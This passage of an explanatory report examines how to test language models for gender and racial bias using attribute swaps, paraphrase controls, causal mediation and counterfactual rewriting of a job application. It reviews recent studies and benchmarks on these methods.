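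Their benchmark did not show the expected penalty for low status. White men's names received the lowest average scores in all four sets of hiring results that remained significant after statistical correction, although no model had inferred lower status from a White-coded name. The differences were small, at most 2.7 points out of 100 between the highest and lowest groups.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether the first link predicts the effect on decisions. The study used Chilean surnames, some strongly associated with the country's elite. To measure the first link, it asked eight models to divide 100 points among possible levels of university prestige and types of secondary school for each surname. All eight gave elite surnames more high-status points than common ones, by 6 to 62 points, though the difference was not statistically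 significant in one model. A comparison with rare surnames that have no elite association showed that rarity alone did not explain the differences.

The same models then scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared once with an elite surname, once with a common one and once with no name. The surname made almost no difference. For five models, the results ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimates for two others were too imprecise to rule this out, and the last, Llama 4 Maverick, favoured elite surnames by only 0.15 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the strongest association (62 points), scored applicants an average of 0.01 points higher with a common surname than with an elite one.

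Across the eight models, the correlation between association and scoring difference was 0.201, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample. Across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, it was 0.065. These correlations are weak evidence because there was so little difference in scoring to predict. The near-zero scoring differences are more informative, because they show that a strong association in a name probe is not enough to conclude that a model discriminates.

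These results do not rule out an effect of inferred status. Each profile stated four kinds of evidence relevant to the decision, leaving few gaps for a model to fill from the surname. The study also found no reliable elite advantage when prompts gave no explicit weights for the evidence, but those prompts still included the evidence. It did not run its planned checks on repeated runs, English-language prompts and a different provider because spending had passed a preset limit of $6.75. An application that leaves out something important, such as seniority, would be a harder test.

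In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for the inference in a model's internal activations. They compared activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those on sentences from beginners. The difference gave them a direction that roughly represents how competent the user seems. They then asked three small models questions from 20 professions, adding either a demographic detail ("I'm a woman") or that detail and an occupation ("I'm a woman, and I'm a developer").

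According to the paper's main text, income, gender and race shifted the internal estimate of competence, but the caption of its central chart reports no significant differences for gender and race. The caption may refer only to the difficulty of the models' written answers. Adding a relevant occupation generally raised the estimate and narrowed the gaps in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but it often widened them in Gemma-2-9B. Stating a relevant fact therefore tends to reduce the attribute's influence, but a tester can't assume that it will.

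Fuentes and Mueller also examined the second link, using 111 résumés for a job in information technology. When they pushed Gemma-2-9B's activations away from the competence direction, the share of candidates it would hire fell from 78% to 53%. But names suggesting different races and genders produced no significant differences in hiring rates. The model's estimate of competence could affect its decisions, but any shift caused by the names was too small to change many of them. Because a small shift can leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged, a tester looking for inferred features should also record a score or the probability of each answer.

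### Direct or statistical discrimination

Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone uses group membership to fill in missing information about an individual. They contrast this with animus, or dislike of the group itself, which DeSante's experiment was meant to isolate. In the example of Maria's children, the 4 points are statistical discrimination and the other 2 are a response to gender itself. An attribute swap combines them into a direct effect of 6.

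There is a good case for calling all 6 points direct. The legal test that Pearl translated into a formula changes the employee's sex and keeps "everything else" the same. That phrase most naturally refers to facts about Maria, not to the model's inferences about her. If she has no children, the model deducts points for children she does not have and would deduct fewer if she were Mark, so her actual circumstances do not explain the difference.

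The same reasoning applies when the hospital permits the inferred feature to affect the score. The hospital may let gender affect the score through experience, because it wants experienced nurses. That doesn't justify a model guessing that a woman has less experience when her application leaves it out. The guess lets her name affect the score through a path that bypasses her actual experience, and the hospital's permission doesn't cover that path.

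Wang and colleagues found that the class, religion and politics their models assigned often differed significantly from population figures. The term "statistical discrimination" may therefore also be misleading, because it suggests that the guess at least matches the group's true average. Morla and colleagues' models cannot all be right, since one classified 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status and another classified none of the same names that way.

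The two parts are still worth separating because they have different remedies. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving some respondents information about a possible mediator and withholding it from others. For Maria, the tester would run the swap on the original application and again on a version that says the applicant has no children. The gap would fall from 6 points to 2, and that 4-point drop would be the part due to the guess. Dafoe and colleagues caution that this works only if the added information changes beliefs about that feature and no other.

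The result can also depend on what the added sentence says. Suppose the model deducted 10 points from mothers and nothing from fathers. Stating that the applicant has no children would again leave a gap of 2 points, but stating that the applicant has two young children would widen it to 12, so the tester needs to try both. Even then, a remaining gap does not prove animus, because the model may be inferring something else that the prompt doesn't state.

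If the prompt leaves out seniority, the hospital can ask every applicant for it. The hospital should not ask whether applicants have children, so it has to stop the model from deducting points for having them.

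## Whether an attribute swap is one well-defined change

Changing "Maria" to "Mark" is only one way to change the gender in an application. If the form gave initials instead of a first name, the tester could change the pronouns or write "male nurse" in the first line. Suppose the new name adds 6 points to the score, the pronouns alone add 2, and "male nurse" subtracts 1. The tester then can't report a single effect of gender, because the three edits give different results.

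The condition that fails here is called treatment variation irrelevance. It requires every version of a treatment to have the same effect. If k and k′ are two ways of telling the model that the applicant's gender is a, then

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every applicant.

If running and weightlifting affect high blood pressure differently, "exercise" is not one well-defined treatment for it, and a question about "the effect of exercise" has no single answer.

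Yang and colleagues, who apply the condition to prompts, describe three ways to proceed. A tester can define the treatment more narrowly, for example as changing "Maria" to "Mark", and make no claim about gender in general. They can instead try many versions of the swap and check that the effect is stable, or look for an average over versions that still has a clear meaning.

Which of these helps depends on why the results differ. The model may react to any rewording, or the name and the label may convey different information besides gender. Some critics also argue that gender and race cannot change while everything else stays the same. If so, no wording would isolate their effect.

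### Different cues for the same group

In the largest comparison of cues, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used prompts in which people ask for advice about themselves. The users want to know whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to ask for, or whether something that happened to them was illegal. The researchers chose questions whose correct answers don't depend on the user's race or gender. They expanded 501 existing prompts into 14,440 and combined these with four types of cue, which gave 14.8 million prompts in all:

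- a first name, in a note about the user placed before the question;
- an explicit label in the same kind of note, such as "User is a Black male";
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group;
- dialect, for which a language model rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2. For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the model's answer without a cue. They then correlated these shifts across prompts. If two cues for the same group were interchangeable, they would move the same answers by similar amounts, and the correlation would be close to 1.

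| Cues compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other types of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |

The type of cue affected the shifts more than the group did. Shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the cue type was the same, while shifts for one group under different cue types had a correlation of 0.66. However, correlation does not capture a constant difference between groups. If a model told every Black user to ask for $1,000 less than a White user with the same question, the correlation would still be 1. Part of the similarity may also come from the format, since Black and White names both appear in the same kind of note.

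Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average outcomes of the two groups in nine combinations of three tasks and three models. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count was also eight for gender. A single cue disagreed with the direction that most cues gave in the same combination 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

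The majority direction may be wrong, and many of the gaps were small. Names and conversations usually produced almost no average difference between Black and White users. With so many prompts, even a tiny gap can have a narrow confidence interval, so some of these reversals may have little practical importance, though they still matter to an auditor who reports which group a model favours.

To find out why the cues differed, the researchers asked the models to state each user's race, with "unknown" as an option. Llama and GPT-5.2 identified users as Black over 99% of the time from an explicit label, 5% to 36% of the time from Black-coded names, depending on the model and the list, and less than 2% of the time from conversations. Morla and colleagues' models had identified the intended race every time, but they were given only a name and a direct question about it.

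OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Its advice apparently changed because of the wording, without any inference about race that the question could detect. A hidden inference remains possible, because a model's answer to such a question is not direct evidence of how it works internally. The cues also differed in ordinary features of text such as reading level, which dialect lowered and conversations raised. Reading level helped to predict the answers in all nine combinations. The dialect gap compares African American Vernacular English with the original prompts in standard English, not with a White dialect.

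Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with seven models and six cues. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit label, placed either in the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or in the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, written by real people or generated by language models. They tested each cue on eight tasks for gender, race and age, which gave 24 comparisons per cue.

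| Cue | Comparisons with a significant difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Conversation with a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit label in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

An auditor could therefore find almost no bias or bias nearly everywhere, depending on the cue. The cue could also change the direction of the bias. On two tasks, judging who was at fault in personal disputes and writing about political issues, explicit labels reversed the usual order of results for Black and White users in the conversations.

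Yet the correlations between the six cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, much higher than most of those between Tonneau and colleagues' cue types. One reason is probably that Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, not how much each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. A software engineer will get a higher salary recommendation than a cashier under any cue, which raises the correlation even if the cues have different effects. Weeber and colleagues also did not test dialect, the cue that differed most from the others in the first study.

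Even an explicit label can convey more than the attribute it states. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into sentences and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Many models misclassified sentences about White people as negative unusually often. The researchers suspect the cause is a writing convention rather than hostility to White people. American texts often mention race when someone is not White and omit it when they are, so "a White cartoonist" is an odd phrase. Similarly, people write "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse", so adding either label to an application might change more than the stated gender.

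Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people actually use and reporting the result for each, along with the range. The hospital would start with the cues in its own applications. If every form has a first name and none has a gender label, the result for names describes what applicants will experience. If labels gave a different result, the result for names would still be correct, but the tester should not call it the effect of gender in general.

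### How much any rewording changes

A model can also change its answer after an edit that has nothing to do with gender, so the rate of changes after a gender swap can overstate how much the model depends on gender. Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered terms in 919 medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They also paraphrased one sentence of each question and left the gender alone. A model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model with 70 billion parameters changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, and that difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.038).

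The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap for the comparison to be fair. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, raising the share of reworded text from 5% to 60% raised the share of changed answers from 6% to 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the length of the edits:

1. They measured the share of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that the gender swap changed.
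2. They had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original while changing a similar share, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point.
3. They ran the model on the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase.
4. They tested whether the swap moved the output further than the paraphrase did.

In one patient's message, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase did too, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

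For the last step, they calculated for each prompt

Δ = d(original, swapped) − d(original, paraphrased),

where d is a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers moved. If Δ is reliably above zero on average, the model responds more to the swap than to rewording. Probabilities also register shifts too small to change an answer.

Yang and colleagues applied this method to MedPerturb, a benchmark of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that changes of gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues tested every combination of four edits, three questions about treatment, five measures of change and two Llama models, making 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only 5 were significant, all from adding colourful language, such as exclamation marks and "really", to the smaller model's prompts.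 None of the 60 tests that swapped or removed gender was significant. The method does detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's.

Rerunning the same prompt is a weaker check than paraphrasing it, because it shows how much a model's answers vary by chance but not how they respond to new words. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repeated runs of the original. Only 2 of those 14 also produced significantly more change than a paraphrase. The two checks used different statistics, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2.

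### Changes that point in one direction

Yang and colleagues also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. They used 70 scenarios and compared a white, 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles that differed in race, gender or age. The larger Llama model strongly favoured some of the other profiles. For example, changing the man's race to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.00, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 profiles produced significantly more change than a paraphrase of the same length.

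This null result does not show that the model ignored race, because the tests compared the sizes of the changes and not their directions. Suppose changing the gender in four applications raises every score by 3 points, while paraphrasing them raises two scores by 3 and lowers the other two by 3. The average size of the change is 3 points in both cases, but only the gender swap changes the average score, raising it by 3 points. A test based only on size would miss this consistent advantage for one gender.

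Yang and colleagues tested whether swapping gender shifts a model's output in a consistent direction, using 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. They asked two Qwen models for each person's profession, swapped the gender, and estimated the change in the log-odds of "professor". Making the person female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5 in both models, a highly significant effect. The swap rarely changed the answer, because the models usually gave their answer a very high probability. In the larger model, it changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. An auditor who counted changed answers would have found a negligible effect, but a small, consistent penalty could still affect a hospital's ranking of applicants by score.

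In the biography test, models guess a person's job rather than decide whether to hire or promote them. The test shows that a gender effect can remain after comparison with paraphrases, but not that the models would score Maria lower. Yang and colleagues did not apply the same directional test to DiscrimEval because its profiles don't form simple opposite pairs like "male to female" and "female to male". They describe their result as a reanalysis on different models, not a contradiction of the original study, which tested Claude 2.0.

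Random changes tend to cancel out in an average, but rewording can shift results consistently in one direction. In another experiment, the researchers repeated an earlier study of racial bias in pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, a very old model. They compared the model's probability of refusing treatment for 28 pairs of demographic groups and found five significant differences after correction. Paraphrasing the descriptions without changing the patient's race produced significant shifts in 18 of 28 tests. A tester who finds a consistent shift after changing race should therefore check whether paraphrases produce a similar one.

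Yang and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. A paraphrase may alter the meaning, especially in a medical description, where a small change of emphasis can suggest a different illness. Such a change makes the comparison too strict and can hide a real effect. Their medical datasets were small. They interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from that of rewording, not as proof that gender has no effect. The most sensitive measures require the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

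These results make a 6-point gap on Maria's application alone hard to interpret. If harmless paraphrases also move her score by 6 points, the gap may have little to do with gender. Repeating the swap on hundreds of applications, with several paraphrases of each, would show whether the score keeps moving in the same direction. Repetition averages out the noise from rewording, but it doesn't remove the effect of other information a cue carries. If "Mark" suggests a different age or social class from "Maria", the same error will appear in every application that uses those names.

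### Whether gender can change by itself

The most fundamental objection is that there may be no fact about what would happen if only someone's gender or race changed. By contrast, the earlier question of why nurses take career breaks has an answer, even if the tester doesn't know it. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that many features researchers treat as effects of gender or race are part of what those categories are.

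Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, distinguish constitutive relations from causal ones. A cause comes before its effect, as when a rock breaks a window. The atoms in a water molecule instead make it water, and removing a hydrogen atom leaves something else. Their main social example is Catholicism. The Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection help make Catholicism the religion it is. If all Catholics gave them up, we could not assume that being Catholic would still mean the same thing or have the same effects. A researcher who draws an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and asks for the effect of being Catholic with attendance held fixed is therefore treating a constitutive relation as a causal one.

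Causal graphs depend on modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Pearl's calculation for Berkeley changes the sex on the application form and keeps the choice of department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that mathematics is "a male-y thing". More men than women apply to study it, and people associate it with men. If this is part of the social meaning of sex, then sex would mean something different in a world where women and men chose mathematics equally often, and that world would differ from ours by more than one arrow removed from the graph. An effect of sex there might tell us little about whether the admissions process discriminates in our world.

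They defend the argument with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair and irrational, but it is not wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no wider social importance. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become a more serious wrong. The supposed indirect effects of a category therefore help explain why acting on it directly is discrimination. On this view, an analyst who removes them to isolate the effect of sex also removes part of the reason for measuring that effect.

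Kohler-Hausmann's earlier article on race, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), applied the objection to studies that send out identical résumés under different names. Identical credentials need not mean the same thing. In a city with segregated schools of unequal quality, an employer may read a high-school diploma differently for a Black applicant and a white one. Similarly, a man and a woman who apply for a job with the same résumé and in identical skirts differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something different on a man. The captaincy of a women's rugby team in Maria's application would also mean something different if the applicant were a man.

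Kohler-Hausmann still thinks such studies can be good evidence of discrimination if employers treat the two applicants differently. The evidence is good because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same response, not because the study has isolated race. The judgement about what applicants deserve has to come from outside the experiment.

### Changing the perception instead

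Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, had already proposed another way to make the question answerable, which is to study the decision maker's perception of a trait instead of the trait itself. An experimenter can change what a reader believes about a defendant's race, even though nobody can change the race itself just before a trial. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that a natural starting point for the treatment is the moment the decision maker first perceives the trait. Maria's schooling, experience and career break come before the hospital reads her name, so the tester may hold them fixed.

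This is a good description of what an attribute swap does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call the view the predominant approach in causal inference research and say that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment".

But the proposal relies on its own version of treatment variation irrelevance. Kohler-Hausmann points out that Greiner and Rubin assume the decision does not depend on how a perception arises. Tonneau and colleagues' results contradict that assumption for language models, since a name, a label and a dialect for the same group led to different advice. The experimenter also controls only the signal, not the perception. GPT-5.2 correctly inferred the race of nearly all the users labelled as Black but of only a minority of those with Black-coded names. A small gap for names could therefore mean that the model treats the groups alike, or that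 it rarely inferred the user's group.

Kohler-Hausmann's main reply is that treating race as something the decision maker perceives does not separate it from its social meaning. People read the same credentials differently from the start depending on the race they perceive, rather than seeing neutral credentials and then adding a race to them.

For a language model, the existing mathematics can represent part of this reply. In the earlier toy model, the A·M term made the same career break count more against a woman than against a man, and the tester could still calculate all four scores. Editing one application changes neither what gender means in society nor the model, so the modularity assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject for social categories is much less of a problem for a single prompt. They accept that researchers can describe an unusual individual, such as a Catholic who never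 attends Mass, and observe how a decision maker responds.

The objection is stronger against the conclusions people draw from those scores. If Mark scores 6 points higher than Maria, the gap is a difference in how the model responds to two texts. Calling it the effect of gender alone assumes that the rest of the application means the same thing in both. Calling it discrimination requires a reason why the two texts deserve the same score, which is easy to give for eight years of nursing experience but harder for the captaincy of a women's team, which is odd only in Mark's application.

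Greiner and Rubin's proposal does not help with a propagated edit, which depends on what Maria's life would have been like as a man, long before the model or anyone at the hospital read her application. If some of her experiences are part of what it is to be a woman in her society, more data about nurses' careers will not fully determine which of those experiences Mark should keep. The tester can still write a plausible Mark, with a shorter break and a place on the men's team, and explain why he is a useful comparison. But the tester has chosen this career for a man with a similar background, and other testers could defend a different one.

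## Rewriting a description so that dependent features change too

Others can more easily check any career a tester gives Mark if the tester builds it in steps and records the assumption behind each one. The steps below apply abduction, action and prediction to a text.

### From Maria's application to Mark's

1. List the stated features. Maria's application gives her name and pronouns, eight years' experience, a three-year career break and the captaincy of a women's rugby team. Suppose it also gives her age and the year she qualified, eleven years ago.
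2. Draw the graph. Arrows run from gender to the name, the pronouns, the break and the team, and from the break to experience. No arrow runs from gender to age or, by assumption, to the year of qualification.
3. Infer the background factors. The tester asks why a woman with this history might have taken three years off, and what made her a captain.
4. Set gender to "man".
5. Rewrite the descendants of gender in causal order and copy everything else. The break comes first, because Mark's experience is eleven years minus his break.

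The third step rarely has a single answer. Suppose 70% of women with applications like Maria's took the break for a child and 30% for a dying parent. Suppose also that nine in ten fathers take no break and the tenth takes one year, while sons care for a dying parent exactly as daughters do. Mark's break then has a probability distribution, and the hospital's model might score the possible versions of him like this:

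| Mark's break | Mark's experience | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 years | 63% | 64 |
| one year | 10 years | 7% | 62 |
| three years | 8 years | 30% | 58 |

Weighted by probability, the versions of Mark average 62 points. Maria scores 52, so the total effect is about 10 points. A tester who wrote only the most likely version of Mark would report 12 points.

The tester has to draw the career break first and then calculate the years of experience from it. If the tester draws them separately, Mark could end up having qualified eleven years ago and never taken a break, but with only eight years' experience. A model might well rate him lower because of the three missing years.

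For the rugby line, Mark might have captained the men's team, been an ordinary player or not played at all. Combined with the three possible breaks, that already makes nine versions of Mark. The tester could instead write "captained a university rugby team" in both applications, which avoids the choice but alters Maria's application too. Some lines, like the asymmetric insults in Garg and colleagues' comments, have no counterpart. If Maria had chaired a network for women in medicine, it would be hard to say what Mark chaired.

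*Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) offers one way to choose which features to change. It uses a definition of fairness that holds fixed every feature, apart from the protected attribute, that directly affects the outcome. In its recruitment example, changing an applicant's gender may change their given name but not their education, because education affects job performance. If experience and leadership affect how well a nurse would do after promotion, Mark keeps his eight years' experience and is still a captain, but his team becomes the men's team. He also keeps the break, because the dates would not add up without it. This is the partly propagated edit from the start of the report. It does not measure the total effect, because it blocks the path through experience.

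### Three ways to write the new application

A hand-written template gives the tester the most control. The tester writes the application once, leaves blanks for the name, pronouns, break, experience and team, and fills them in for each version of Mark, so nothing outside the blanks can change by accident. But the tester has to foresee every sentence that depends on gender, and real nurses' applications don't fit one template. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) describes manual editing as accurate but expensive and keyword replacement as limited in coverage.

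A second method fits equations to population data. From employment records, a statistician could estimate how long men and women of a given age and family situation stay away from work, use the estimates to draw the length of a break for Mark, and have a language model turn the new list of features into prose. Toker and colleagues followed the same steps, with equations they wrote themselves, for texts about job candidates, diseases and workplace violence. The equations make the assumptions about breaks explicit, but details such as rugby are hard to model this way because few employment records mention them.

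The writing step adds another difficulty because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs on the same features produce different applications. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, show how to hold this randomness fixed. A model gives every possible next word a score, and its random choice is equivalent to adding a random number to each score and picking the word with the highest total. The researchers infer random numbers that could have produced an existing text, alter the model, and generate the text again with the same numbers. Reusing the numbers can keep the wording steadier, but they are background factors of the writing, not of Maria's life, so we can't use them to infer why she took a break.

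In the third method, the tester gives a language model the original application and asks it to make the change while keeping the confounders fixed and leaving the mediators free. Gat and colleagues use the causal graph to decide what to hold fixed. The tester can also tell the model that the change may affect the mediators. For Maria, the tester would ask for a male applicant with the same age and year of qualification, and point out that gender may affect the break, the experience and the team. To measure the direct effect instead, the tester asks the model to keep the mediators fixed too.

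Gat and colleagues tried both versions on a patient's message about a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their graph, the sore throat is a mediator, because a cough can cause it, and the loss of taste is a confounder. When they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms the same, it did so. When they told it to hold only the loss of taste constant and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat, one rewrite left the sore throat largely as it was and another made it milder.

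Both rewrites are possible, since a sore throat can have other causes. But Gat and colleagues warn that a model may not produce the different rewrites in the right proportions. They recommend generating several and suggest that weighting them by probability might correct this. If nine rewrites in ten gave Mark no break, the tester could give those nine less weight, but weighting would not help if none of the ten gave him a three-year break.

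The main experiment used restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand, for example to turn rude service into friendly service. The researchers compared each method's estimate of an edit's effect on a rating model with the estimate based on the human edit. ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.32, or 0.30 when the prompt included three examples. Using a random real review with the desired feature instead of a rewrite gave an error of 0.66. Averaging over ten rewrites reduced ChatGPT's error to 0.29 without examples and 0.28 with them.

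This is good evidence that language models can change one feature and leave the others alone, but weak evidence about propagated edits. In the causal graph for these reviews, food, service, ambience and noise do not affect one another, so the task never tested whether a model can identify which other features should change.

### Writing what usually goes with the change

Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested that ability directly with *CoBe* (Counterfactual Benchmark), which contains 2,377 scenarios from seven areas, including medicine, engineering and everyday behaviour. The scenarios average 38 words, and each comes with a request, in ordinary language, to rewrite it as if something had been different. A valid answer has to follow the three steps of abduction, action and prediction, so it changes only what the requested event would affect.

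In one scenario, a surgeon sees a fractured thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation, which the staff find unsurprising. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to rewrite the text as if he had recommended physiotherapy. In a valid rewrite, the bone is still broken and the staff are baffled. The model instead wrote that the bone was intact, which made physiotherapy a sensible choice.

Raghavan and colleagues call this associational generation. The model was asked what the change would cause, but it described a scenario that usually accompanies the change. Most patients who get physiotherapy don't have a broken thigh bone, but recommending physiotherapy doesn't cause a broken thigh bone to heal.

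The benchmark checks for five errors, and any one of them makes a rewrite invalid:

- changing events that do not depend on the intervention;
- failing to change events that do;
- using the wrong connecting word, such as "because" where the new story needs "despite";
- moving a quantity in the wrong direction;
- changing an unstated background fact that should have stayed fixed.

Each model answered three phrasings of every request, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answers.

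| Model | Valid rewrites |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 55.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4% |
| Gemma-27B | 48.5% |
| Phi-4 | 43.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 33.6% |

The top three frontier models averaged 53.94%. All the models were prone to the first error, and how the request was phrased made little difference. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the scores may not describe current systems.

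The judge was also stricter than human experts. Three experts rated 100 rewrites by one of the models, and the judge disagreed with their majority on 23, rejecting 21 that the majority had accepted. The published agreement figures imply that the majority accepted 67 of the 100 and the judge only 48. Raghavan and colleagues attribute the disagreements to specialist knowledge and points of grammar that the raters missed.

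That explains some cases, but a few of the benchmark's own answers are debatable. In one scenario, someone hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise for a morning ceremony. When asked to make parking plentiful, GPT-5.4-Pro had the person leave after sunrise. The benchmark counts this as an error because the ceremony is in the morning anyway, but many readers would assume that the person left early because of the parking.

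In a fairness test, associational generation would produce a typical man instead of Maria's counterpart. *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation* (Hu and Li, 2022) notes that models asked for a biography of a woman tend to produce a nurse or a yoga teacher, and for a man an architect or an attorney. The same tendency could give Mark a different job, or the career of the average male nurse. Suppose the hospital's male nurses average five years' experience. A model that described a typical male nurse would give Mark five years, although he would most likely have eleven. A scoring rule based on experience alone would then seem to favour Maria, who has eight years, even though her most likely counterpart would outscore her.

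Stereotypes can also enter through style. For another dataset, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 edit a tweet supporting feminism to sound as if a teenage girl had written it. The result began "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". If a model gave less weight to that tweet than to the original, the slang might be the reason. A tester who recorded the difference as an effect of gender or age would be measuring the model's response to the stereotype in GPT-4's edit.

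### Keeping the causal laws and changing the past

Changing an earlier event is not always a mistake. In another scenario in the benchmark, steel with too much carbon becomes brittle and breaks in a forge. When asked what would have happened if the steel had not broken, Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the carbon content. This is wrong under the benchmark's standard, because an intervention on the breakage leaves its causes unchanged, but it is a good answer under another rule for counterfactuals.

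von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give a formal version of this rule. Instead of overriding an equation, as an intervention does, a backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background factors. Their example has three equations:

- X = U₁
- Y = X + U₂
- Z = X + Y + U₃

Suppose that X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, which makes U₃ equal to −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z is 3. Under backtracking, the higher Y must come from a change in U₂, X or both. If U₂ was larger by 1, Z is again 3. If X was larger by 1, Z is 4, and if each was larger by a half, Z is 3.5. There are infinitely many such answers, so the analyst weights them with a probability distribution over how the background might have differed, usually one that favours small differences.

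People use both rules. In psychological experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but most did not backtrack when asked about its effects. Some of the models' apparent errors in the benchmark may therefore reflect a different reading of the question. The human ratings can't show whether they do, because raters were told to reject rewrites that changed earlier events. Backtracking is a weaker explanation for the intact thigh bone, since the surgeon could have recommended physiotherapy for some other reason.

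For Maria, the two rules often agree because nothing in her graph causes gender. Changing her gender produces the same Mark under both rules, as long as the other background factors stay fixed. The rules differ when the tester also fixes the value of a mediator, as an attribute swap does by giving Mark a three-year break. Backtracking cannot produce a counterfactual with this Mark in the first toy model, because no man in that model takes a break under any circumstances.

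In the later model, the break lasts 0.5 + 1.5A + U years, where A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Maria has U = 1, so her break lasts three years. A man takes three years off only if U = 2.5. Under backtracking, Mark must therefore have had stronger reasons than Maria to stay away from work, such as a parent who was ill for longer, and any other line in the application that depends on those reasons should change too. An intervention instead gives him the three-year break and leaves U at 1.

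Unrestricted backtracking could also alter circumstances unrelated to the break. In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, de Aguas and Jullum (2026) have the modeller name the background factors that may differ and hold the rest at their actual values. The tester could let Mark's family circumstances vary but fix whatever determined his age and year of qualification. If too few factors can vary, the tester may be unable to produce the Mark they want. The restriction applies to background factors, so a tester who wants to keep a stated feature fixed still needs the causal model to work out which factors to fix.

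Backtracking can also test for unfairness without changing anyone's gender. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, keep the protected attribute as it is and ask what would have had to be different for the person to get a different outcome. In their example, an employer makes an offer to anyone who has the qualifications or belongs to the majority group, so only minority applicants need the qualifications to get the job.

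The hospital's model is score = 70 − 4M − 3A − A·M, where M is the length of the break in years and A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A woman reaches 60 points only if her break lasted 1.4 years or less, while a man reaches 60 with a break of up to 2.5 years. Maria's break would have had to be 1.6 years shorter for her to reach 60.

This approach avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to changing gender alone, because it never changes gender. Bynum and colleagues acknowledge that it answers a different question. It shows what the hospital's model requires of women and of men, but not how Maria would have scored as a man. Someone also has to decide which of her circumstances could have been different.

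### Checking a rewrite

A rewritten application should first make sense as a whole. Some checks are mechanical, such as subtracting the break from the years since qualification. Others require reading every sentence that mentions a changed feature. If Maria's application describes her break as maternity leave, that description can't appear in Mark's. If the break is removed, a phrase such as "Despite three years away" has to be removed too.

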